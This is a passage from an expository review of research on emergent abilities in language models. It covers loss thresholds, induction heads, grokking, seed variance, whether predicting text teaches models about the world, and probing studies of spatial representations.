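The threshold that Du and colleagues found is more a bend in the curve than a jump. Once the loss drops below 2.2, scores rise gradually as it continues to fall. A researcher who had seen the start of this rise could extend the curve, but couldn't predict the rise from the flat part alone.

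The value of 2.2 applies only to these models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Du and colleagues found that scores also follow the loss in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but could not check the threshold there. Even the largest Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the LLaMA results they needed were not public. They tested continuous scores only on the multiple-choice exams, not on the word problems. They also warn that larger models may not bring new thresholds.

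A later experiment on an artificial task gives the loss view some support. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models had to resume a sequence that had appeared earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired the ability at nearly the same loss. In one comparison, however, the smallest model acquired it at a somewhat higher loss than the others.

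### Skill at the task or skill at the test

A score can also rise because a model gets better at working out what the test requires. Lu and colleagues argue that many reported emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt. On this view, a larger model becomes better at inferring the task from the examples, and then applies knowledge that smaller models may also have. Improvement in this one skill could raise scores on tests as different as unscrambling words and classifying sentences, without the model acquiring a separate skill for each. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly divides some of these abilities into memory, knowledge of language and inference from examples, and recommends testing a model without examples before calling an ability emergent. If the jump in score then disappears, it probably came from better use of the examples.

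Du and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this idea, though their study wasn't designed to test it. Scores improved from the start on every test set without examples in the prompt, and the four sets with a threshold all had examples. That fits the explanation, but several other sets with examples showed no threshold. One of them, RACE, uses multiple-choice exam questions in a format much like MMLU's, so trouble with using examples can't be the whole reason for the late start on MMLU. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder because it requires much broader knowledge, while RACE supplies an article to answer from.

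If Lu and colleagues are right, researchers have fewer abilities to explain, but they still have to explain in-context learning, which may itself appear suddenly. One ability that Baherwani and colleagues saw appear abruptly was repeating a pattern from earlier in the prompt, a simple use of context.

How well a model's training has prepared it for a test can also affect whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine what happens when developers use their knowledge of the tests to train a model. They distinguish this from cheating, in which the test questions enter the training data. Newer models seem to perform better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but after the researchers adjusted for this preparation, old and new models followed the same scaling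 law. MMLU scores also began to rise at a much smaller model size, and most of the reported jumps they examined disappeared, including some that the choice of score could not explain.

This challenges the claim of sudden abilities more seriously than the mirage argument does, because it also applies to jumps that persist under continuous scores. The same cause may partly explain the MMLU threshold at 2.2, although the early improvement on RACE suggests that unfamiliarity with multiple choice was not the only obstacle.

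The form of a question can affect when a model's knowledge becomes apparent. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks how well a language model retrieves facts in several kinds of test during training. The model became competent at completing sentences by 70,000 training steps, at open questions by 85,000 and at multiple choice by 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took until 868,000. A researcher who used ordinary multiple choice instead of sentence completion would conclude that the model acquired this kind of knowledge about 40% later.

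### Gradual change and new abilities

Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing score but grows steadily under a finer one. By Wei and colleagues' definition, it counts only if it could not have been predicted from smaller models. Whether the ability is new in kind is a separate question. A model that gets half the digits of a sum right is useless for bookkeeping, while one that almost never makes a mistake can do the job, even if models improved gradually from one to the other. Anderson's molecules likewise go from flipping constantly to keeping a fixed shape as they get larger, without any threshold.

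A sudden rise in scores may involve very little new ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models retrained on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, with only the random seed varied. Some then scored near 0% on MMLU and others 25% or more. The models near 0% had failed to answer in the required format, and guessing among the four options gives 25%, so much of the gap reflects only whether a model had learned to name one of the options.

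An abrupt rise also doesn't show that a skill goes beyond the training data. *Position* cites a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data. A model could improve sharply on such questions by remembering similar ones.

By contrast, Han and colleagues' models improved only gradually at answering questions about images, a kind of data that their text pretraining did not include.

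## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

Krakauer and colleagues asked for evidence of what changes inside a network, in addition to test scores. Most of that evidence comes from small models, because researchers can follow one simple ability through training there and examine the network just before and just after it appears. In the best-studied cases in language models, the change is in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words.

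### Attention and the induction head

A transformer keeps a vector for every token in its input. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the token itself, and each layer of the network adds to it. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, while the rest of the layer processes each vector separately.

For each token, an attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over that token and the earlier ones. In "The cup fell and it broke", a head processing "it" might put 90% of its weight on "cup", so the vector for "it" receives mostly information about the cup. To set the weights, the head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and a model has to learn useful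 patterns from its training text.

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the input. Suppose the input is "lamp river seven lamp river". The words are random, so nothing in the training text makes "seven" a likely continuation, but the repetition does. Predicting it takes two heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the one just before it and copies information about that word forward. The vector at "seven" now also encodes that "river" came before it.
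2. In the later layer, the induction head at the final "river" has a query that matches keys encoding "river came before". It therefore attends to "seven" and copies it, which raises the probability of "seven" as the next word.

An ordinary single-layer transformer can't do this, because the second head needs the output of the first. The rule works for any words, including sequences absent from the training data. But it does not go beyond the training task, because real text often repeats names and phrases, so using the rule improves next-token prediction.

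### An abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the first account of how suddenly induction heads form. The researchers examined 34 transformers at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, the heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which for a large model is the first 1–2% of training.

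The models' use of context improved at the same time. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 before this window and stayed at about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The final value was about the same for models of very different sizes, so small models have this ability too if they have at least two layers.

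The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve. This doesn't contradict the scaling law, which compares the losses that models reach after a given amount of training and doesn't require every training run to be smooth. The new ability also caused some mistakes. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

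Induction heads and better use of context could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the design so that each key could include information from the previous token, which lets a single layer do the work of both heads. One-layer models then learned to use context much better, and deeper models did so earlier in training. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the benefit of context disappeared. They did not run this removal experiment on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational and other mechanisms may contribute.

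*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which small transformers learned part of a task before their performance jumped. The models had to pick the right label using labelled examples in the prompt. They first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, instead of among all five they knew. Then the loss fell suddenly to almost zero, just as the induction heads formed.

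The effect of ordinary training examples seems to build up steadily until the mechanism starts to work, so the jump does not seem to need a burst of special data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window where the heads normally appear.

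The attention heads that first perform a function may not be the ones that perform it later. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with about one billion parameters and found that induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training. Of the heads that qualified as induction heads either then or at the end of training, only about a third qualified at both times. Xu's test misses some heads that still contribute, so the real turnover may be smaller.

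### Hidden progress in grokking

Progress inside a network can begin long before its test score changes. In grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The networks were trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon got all of those right, but they failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when their accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

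Nanda and colleagues studied a trained network and found that it adds numbers by turning each one into a rotation and combining the rotations. They then measured how well earlier versions of the network would do using only this method. That measure started to improve between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Performance on unseen sums jumped afterwards, as a training setting that keeps shrinking the network's weights removed what was left of the memorised answers.

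So a sudden rise in a score can be the last stage of a gradual change. However, the researchers needed to know the finished method before they could measure progress towards it, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Baherwani and colleagues point out that grokking also differs from the jumps seen in language models. In grokking, the training loss has already fallen before the jump, whereas an induction head forms while that loss is still high and helps to lower it.

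### The same ability at different times, or never

Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden changes in the Pythia models, whose developers released saved versions from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. The tasks were simple:

- finishing the second copy of a string
- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt
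- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence received something

An ability counted as present if the model gave the correct next token more probability than any other.

Models of the same size, trained on the same data, acquired the same ability at different times. Some of the smaller models never learned to finish the repeated string, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models acquired abilities more often and earlier.

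The researchers compared the first saved version that had an ability with the version just before it. They recorded each head's attention pattern in the later version and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one, leaving the earlier version's parameters unchanged. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the ability, but no single head was enough. The earlier version must therefore have already had much of what the task required, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which may make the recovery look somewhat stronger than it would on new prompts.

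The change is also abrupt only in a limited sense. For most of training, the saved versions are 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, apart, and the change could be gradual within that interval. Each test used a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them.

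Baherwani and colleagues then used artificial tasks to study why some attention patterns are hard to learn. In one, the input was a row of random zeros and ones, and each output depended on whether a fixed subset of positions contained an odd number of ones. The model had to discover which positions mattered. With eight positions, it could learn subsets of any size. With 16, subsets of about half the positions were the hardest. With 32, models made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps unless each output depended on only one position or on all of them. The number of possible subsets may be part of the reason, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. The overall loss fell in a series of sudden drops. The researchers examined one drop closely and found that it came as two heads learned the positions for a single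 output, which fits theories that models learn skills one by one.

In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. This simple pattern was harder to find in longer rows, and with 512 cells the models learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the models began learning after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

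Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. That could explain why larger Pythia models acquire abilities earlier. But the explanation may not apply to induction heads, because they have to attend to a different place in each text, while the patterns in these artificial tasks depend on fixed positions.

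### Models that succeed and models that fail

If luck affects when a model acquires an ability, comparing one model per size can mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes a much larger test of this, with 200 seeds at each size. Small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that generalised well to the longer numbers and one that did poorly.

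As size increased, the share of models that succeeded and the average score of those models both rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once more models succeeded than failed. The invented example below shows how a steadily rising chance of success can look like a threshold. Successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and each row for a single series shows the scores of models trained at different sizes, one per size.

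| Relative model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 20% | 45% | 75% | 95% |
| Average score over many seeds | 9% | 22% | 43% | 69% | 86% |
| Scores in one series | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Scores in another series | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but a developer who trained the first series would report that the ability appears at size 8, and one who trained the second would report size 4. With these chances, about 70% of such series show a single jump from failure to success. Most of the others go from success back to failure at least once.

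The real experiment did have a minimum size. No seed led to success until the networks had three layers or, in the tests that varied width, two attention heads per layer. At that size, the group of highly successful models suddenly appeared. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so the scores in one series can jump at a size well above the minimum the task requires.

Larger models are not always more likely to succeed. When the researchers trained models to count and then tested them on longer sequences, making the networks wider lowered the average score over part of the range because fewer models succeeded, although those that did kept improving.

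In a grammar task, small models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The training examples of questions fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary. With one mix of training data, three-layer models clustered around 70% on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Six-layer models followed one rule more consistently. Most scored 100% on these sentences, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

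The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Training even a half-billion-parameter model from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into the two groups described earlier. Above 20%, every copy scored at about the level of guessing or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every copy did so at 10%.

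### Chance and the dispute over suddenness

These results are evidence against the claim that the metric creates all the jumps. The half-billion-parameter Qwen models still formed two groups when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the answers, and a statistical test showed that a single group was very unlikely. The addition models also stayed in two groups under a continuous score, and Baherwani and colleagues used a continuous score throughout. In these cases, individual models differ in whether they have acquired the ability.

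But the results also suggest that an ability doesn't appear at a fixed model size. Developers usually train one model per size, so a reported threshold partly reflects chance. Both sides can then be partly right, because the jump is real in a single model, while the chance of acquiring the ability changes smoothly with size. A forecast would have to give both the chance that a model acquires the ability and the score it will get if it does.

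The Qwen result also qualifies Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same pretraining loss have nearly the same scores. The 80 copies split into groups on MMLU, but their losses on the training text formed one smooth group with no sign of that split. Overall loss may therefore be a poor guide to which models have an ability near the point where it appears. This is only one case, though, and the split was mostly about answer format.

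It is uncertain how far these findings apply to today's largest models. Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters, the addition models were smaller still, and the Qwen copies started with nearly all the same weights. Chance may also matter less once a model is well above the minimum size, as it did for the repeated string at 160 million parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who compared training runs and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages regardless of the seed, although a few runs differed substantially. Training hundreds of copies of a model as large as PaLM would be too expensive, so researchers cannot directly measure how much luck affected the thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported.

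## Why might predicting text teach a model about anything but text?

An induction head helps a model predict text by copying what has already appeared. Copying doesn't help with "She left the ice cream in the sun, and by noon it had", because the next word depends on what heat does to ice cream. Many people have seen things melt and written about it. Because people write about the world they perceive, some of the regularities in their writing follow the regularities of that world. A model that has already learned the easier patterns has to learn these regularities to lower its loss further.

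Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that a model has to compress the statistics of text, and that this requires understanding what in the world creates them. For example, what people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so he thought a model could deduce these from next-token prediction. In a later interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

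### Prediction as compression

A program that compresses text saves space by giving likely words short codes. The ideal code for a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a word with probability 1/2 needs one bit and one with probability 1/8 needs three.

Suppose a collection of stories mentions the colour of a banana 1,000 times: 500 times as yellow, 250 as green, 125 as brown and 125 as black. A program that compresses these words as if all four were equally likely uses two bits for each, or 2,000 in total. A program that takes account of the proportions can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, for a total of 1,750 bits. Now suppose a model uses the events of each story, such as someone having bought the banana green a week ago, to give the correct colour a probability of 90% every time. Each mention then takes about 0.15 bits, for a total of about 152. Coding many words together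 makes fractions of a bit possible. Decompressing the words requires the same model, to reproduce the probabilities.

The pretraining loss measures compressed length per token, using natural logarithms instead of base 2. Dividing the loss by 0.693 gives bits per token, so lowering the loss by 10% also shortens the compressed text by 10%.

Training therefore rewards a model for knowing about ripening, which affects what people write, but not for knowing facts that make no difference to any text. We also can't tell from the number of bits how the model made its predictions. The model might encode ripeness as something that increases with time, or it might have stored thousands of separate associations between phrases such as "a week later" and "brown".

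Huh and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why models should tend towards the more general solution as they grow. More data and more tasks leave fewer representations that work for all of them, larger models are more likely to contain the best representation, and neural networks tend to find simple fits to the data. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for a narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

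### Two observers of the same events

Huh and colleagues also give the argument a mathematical form. They imagine a simple world in which separate events happen one after another. Suppose one observer receives a photograph of each event, another receives a sentence about it, and neither has access to the other's records. The derivation has four steps:

1. Some events tend to happen close together. If rain usually follows dark clouds, photographs of rain follow photographs of dark clouds, and sentences about rain follow sentences about dark clouds.
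2. Each observer trains a contrastive learner, a network that must tell pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each record a vector and judges a pair by the dot product of the two vectors, a number that serves as their similarity.
3. If real and random pairs are equally common in training, the odds that a pair (a, b) is real are P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)). The top is how often a and b occur together, and the bottom is how often they would do so by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned similarities equal the PMI plus a constant.
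4. Suppose each kind of record is one-to-one, so that an event always produces the same record and no two events share one. Two photographs then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, and their PMI is the same.

Both learners therefore end up with the same similarities without seeing any of the same data. Their vectors can still differ, because rotating all of a learner's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged.

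### Recovering the order of the colours

An invented example shows how much such similarities can reveal. Suppose someone collects 3,600 pairs of successive colour words from texts and counts how often each combination of first and second word occurs.

| | blue | green | orange | purple | red | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 250 | 125 | 20 | 125 | 40 | 40 |
| green | 125 | 250 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 125 |
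| orange | 20 | 40 | 250 | 40 | 125 | 125 |
| purple | 125 | 40 | 40 | 250 | 125 | 20 |
| red | 40 | 20 | 125 | 125 | 250 | 40 |
| yellow | 40 | 125 | 125 | 20 | 40 | 250 |

Each word makes up a sixth of the mentions, so we would expect 100 cases in every cell if the words were paired at random. Red and orange occur together 125 times, which gives a PMI of log₂(125/100), or 0.32 bits. Red and green occur together only 20 times, so their PMI is log₂(20/100), or −2.32 bits.

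A reader who has never seen a colour can now link each colour word to the two others with which it has the highest PMI. Red links to orange and purple, orange to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue, and blue to purple. The six words form a ring in the order of the colour wheel.

Suppose the same reader gets six paint samples and a measurement of how alike each pair looks, and these similarities also form a ring. The reader still can't tell which sample is red. Calling the orange sample "red", the yellow one "orange" and so on around the ring preserves every similarity, and so does going round in the opposite direction. Twelve ways of matching words to samples fit equally well, and more text would only make the same counts more precise. But if someone names just two samples that are not opposite each other, only one matching remains.

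Xu and Kanan (2026) prove in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that no amount of data or searching can rule out a relabelling that keeps all the distances the same. In their simulations, 64 times as much searching barely improved the matching of nine evenly spaced points on a ring, whereas nine irregular points matched correctly every time. People's judgements of the similarity of nine real hues were uneven enough for the computer to find the right matching. Including paler and darker colours also helps, because it breaks the symmetry of the ring.

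Real text contains patterns like the one in the table. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that such a pattern arranges the word vectors of simple models in a circle, and found the circle in large language models too. In simple models, the circle persisted even when the researchers removed every sentence that named two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. So text can convey a relation between two things that no sentence mentions together.

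Huh and colleagues tried something similar with colour. They calculated the PMI of pixel colours that occur close together in photographs, and took a language model's vectors for 20 colour words. Both roughly matched the layout of human colour perception. But before comparing the layouts, they used the known colour of each word or pixel to rotate, scale and flip each layout to best fit the human one. The result supports the claim about relations between colours, but doesn't show whether a model could tell which colour is which.

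### Where text breaks the assumptions

Text is far from a one-to-one record of events. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that "A dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, and each photograph has many accurate captions. If the writers in the colour example had a single word for green and blue, and never described the difference, no amount of their text would teach a model to tell the two apart. Some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious photograph.

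Writers also choose what to mention. Few say that a dog has four legs, so how often text mentions something may not match how common it is. Bender and Koller note this problem in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020).

Huh and colleagues accept that their proof fails for records that lose information or vary by chance. They suggest a weaker claim, that a text model and an image model become alike up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. The argument then still applies to whatever people put into words, but it no longer implies that text can teach a model everything an image contains.

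The proof also concerns contrastive learners, while language models predict the next token. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, try to connect the two. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give matching vectors to two views of the same thing. They treat next-token prediction as a poor version of this, in which the two views are a passage and its continuation. Both come from the same author, so part of the model's representation encodes style and wording, which no image shares. In their experiments, a network trained on next-token prediction needed about 42 times as many examples as one trained on pairs of different texts about the same scene to become equally similar to an image model. The pairs provide extra information, however, because ordinary text doesn't mark which sentences describe the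 same scene.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that JEPAs trained separately on text and on images learn the same representation, up to a rotation. The theorem assumes that every observation fully determines the scene, that the pairs in both modalities connect the same scenes, and that training has only one best solution apart from rotations. Li (2026) objects in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that these assumptions can conflict. If both views in a pair show the same scene and each fully determines it, any rule that assigns vectors to scenes makes the two views match. Training then doesn't favor placing dogs nearer to wolves than to teapots, and two equally good models may learn unrelated representations.

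This objection does not affect the derivation by Huh and colleagues, which uses pairs of different events that happen close together. But Li also points out that a caption doesn't determine a scene, so the newer theorem doesn't cover the caption experiments. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this gap. No one has yet proved that predicting ordinary text leads to the same representation as learning from images.

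### Symbol grounding and the octopus

Critics doubt that knowing how words relate to each other amounts to knowing what they are about. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who speaks no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and continue forever without reaching anything but more Chinese. Bender and Koller argue that learning a language requires connecting its symbols to the world.

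Bender and Koller separate form, the visible marks or audible sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. What speakers communicate is about something outside language. A model trained only on form therefore has the expressions but lacks the other side of the relation it would have to learn.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting how B will reply to A. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it can reply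 "Cool idea, great job!" without A noticing anything wrong. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails at this point, and that listening for longer wouldn't have helped, because the missing information is not in the messages.

Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments is closer to sight. A system learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller consider this test absurdly unfair, and take that as support for their argument.

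In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun (2022) raise a different objection, that much of what people know was never in words. They reject the old philosophical view that knowing something means thinking the right sentence, and conclude that systems trained on language are "doomed to a shallow understanding". LeCun still held a similar view in April 2026, when he said in a lecture at Brown University that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

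### Can relations stand in for things?

One reply is that much of meaning consists of relations to other meanings, which a model may learn without contact with the things words refer to. Nobody has pointed at a unicorn or a mortgage, but people who understand "mortgage" know how it relates to loans, houses and repayments. Bender and Koller agree that models capture similarities between words and learn "some reflection of meaning", but deny that this is meaning itself. The disagreement is partly about the word "meaning", since both sides accept that text can teach a model that orange lies between red and yellow.

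It is plausible that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, as the story predicts. It is less clear that its advice about the bear would have to be bad, which is the story's other prediction. The octopus has overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model trains on descriptions of sticks, bears and weapons by millions of people. Bender and Koller tried the question on GPT-2, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" One bad answer from a 2019 model doesn't show that training on more text could never produce a good one.

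They also argue that an octopus that hadn't learned what words mean would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep saying new things. But a model can respond correctly to new inputs without having memorised the answers, as it does when it adds numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

Form is also less separate from the world than it looks. Bender and Koller concede that public Java code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and that a learner could learn part of Java's meaning from them. They think it would need help from its developer to recognise and interpret the tests. Next-token prediction already encourages this to some extent, because working out what a program does helps to predict the output written beside it.

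The strongest reply is that a learner with separate collections of text and photographs could, in principle, work out which words go with which images, even if nobody had ever paired them. The colour ring left twelve possible matchings because it was perfectly regular. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) shows that if two representations have the same internal distances and the data have no symmetry, only one matching preserves those distances. This result undermines the claim that the photograph test is impossible in principle, but only if the text and photographs have the same structure.

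Translation offers a partial precedent. Balestriero and LeCun cite work that mapped the word vectors of one language onto those of another with a rotation found without any translated pairs. Bender and Koller acknowledge that highly accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it might instead show that translation doesn't require meaning. However, both languages are systems of words, and images may be organised quite differently.

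### What the two sides predict

If text is a record of the world, a text-only model should learn properties that often affect what people write, such as the order of hues, the relative sizes of animals and which cities are near each other. It should do badly on details that writers leave out or have no words for, such as the exact shade of a particular wall. Larger models should do better as their loss falls, first on commonly described properties and then on rarer ones, until they have learned what the text contains. This view would be less plausible if models kept getting better at predicting text but not at well-documented relations such as the relative sizes of animals.

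Bender and Koller's argument is compatible with the same success with relations, so tests of hue order can't refute it. But it implies that a model trained on text can't tell which image a word refers to until someone supplies a connection, however much text it is trained on. Success at matching separate collections of words and images would count against this. Balestriero and LeCun report that, on a set of 100 kinds of object, the best such matching with ordinary language models placed the correct label in the top five for 56% of images, compared with 5% by chance. Koepke and colleagues caution that results of this kind come from restricted collections and do not carry over to ordinary images and text. Browning and LeCun's view implies that models should do worst where people rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, such as when judging whether a sofa will go round a corner.

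The two accounts also differ over how many examples a model should need to learn to use images. William Molyneux asked in 1688 whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise shapes just by looking. Huh and colleagues, who compare a text-only model to such a person, answer that the person could not at first but would learn quickly with some visual experience, and they cite a study of children given sight that found this. A text-only model should likewise be unable to use raw pixels at first but need relatively few examples to connect them to what it already encodes. In the idealised setting of Balestriero and LeCun, 384 suitable pairs are enough to fix the rotation between two sets of 384-dimensional vectors. A model that had learned nothing relevant to vision from text would not have this advantage.

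## What do text-only models know about sight, sound and space?

Both sides of the dispute over meaning expect a model to learn from text how things relate to each other, such as which hues are similar and which cities are close together. Researchers have tested this on models without a vision encoder. In some studies, they look for these relations in the model's activations. In others, they have the model draw with code, rate sensations, or predict the next value in a photograph or recording.

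### A map in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. They gave each model the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and recorded its activations at the last token of each name. In the largest model, these are a vector of 8,192 numbers.

They then trained a linear probe, which estimates a place's latitude by multiplying each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adding up the results. It does the same for longitude with a second set of weights. The researchers chose the weights using the true coordinates of some of the places and tested the probe on the others. They did not change the language model. If such a simple calculation works on new places, the activations must contain information about location in an accessible form.

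Gurnee and Tegmark did the same with dates. The table gives the probes' R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average.

| What the probe estimated | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
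| Publication date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The estimates improved gradually with model size, most of all for headlines and for obscure bridges and schools in New York. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on two trillion, so the amount of text may matter as well as the number of parameters. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving a place's name made little difference, which suggests that the models encode the location even when they aren't asked for it.

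Much simpler methods can also find some geography in text. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work that recovered the rough positions of a few hundred well-known cities from the way words occur together, and a study by Louwerse and Benesh that worked out the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

### What a probe can miss

A linear probe has thousands of weights and learns from correct answers, so it may supply knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model has only a yes-or-no signal for each country, with no map of where the countries are. To predict latitude, a probe could learn to multiply the signal for France by 47, the one for Norway by 64 and the one for Kenya by 0. It would then put every French city at 47° north, which is accurate enough to score well across the whole world. But the probe would have learned where the countries are from its training coordinates.

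Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by training the probe without any places from one country. They defined the error for a place as the share of all places whose estimated positions were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. Random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, the average error was 7% with the country in the training data and 16% without it. The probe usually placed a missing country correctly relative to the others, but not at its actual coordinates.

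They call this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, because it might instead have signals for larger regions that cross borders. The error for missing countries also barely changed with model size, from 17% for the smallest model to 16% for the other two, so larger models' better scores may reflect more local detail rather than a better map.

A model could also encode something that it never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose activity followed the location or date of whatever the prompt named. They fixed the activation of one date neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model at different values while the model completed "was written in 19…" for a song, a film and a book, and the predicted decade changed for each. This shows that the model uses this neuron for dates, but the experiment did not test places.

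### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence that a model can use a spatial representation. The researchers trained a small transformer on games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the board was a grid.

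After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong when reading the board from the activations. A probe with one extra layer of processing got as few as 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained model. A more complex probe can compute more of the answer itself, but this comparison shows that most of the second probe's success came from the trained model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a linear representation of the board in the same model, so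 the first probe's failure did not mean that the information was absent or hard to extract.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used this board. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For positions that can't occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore used the board to choose its moves.

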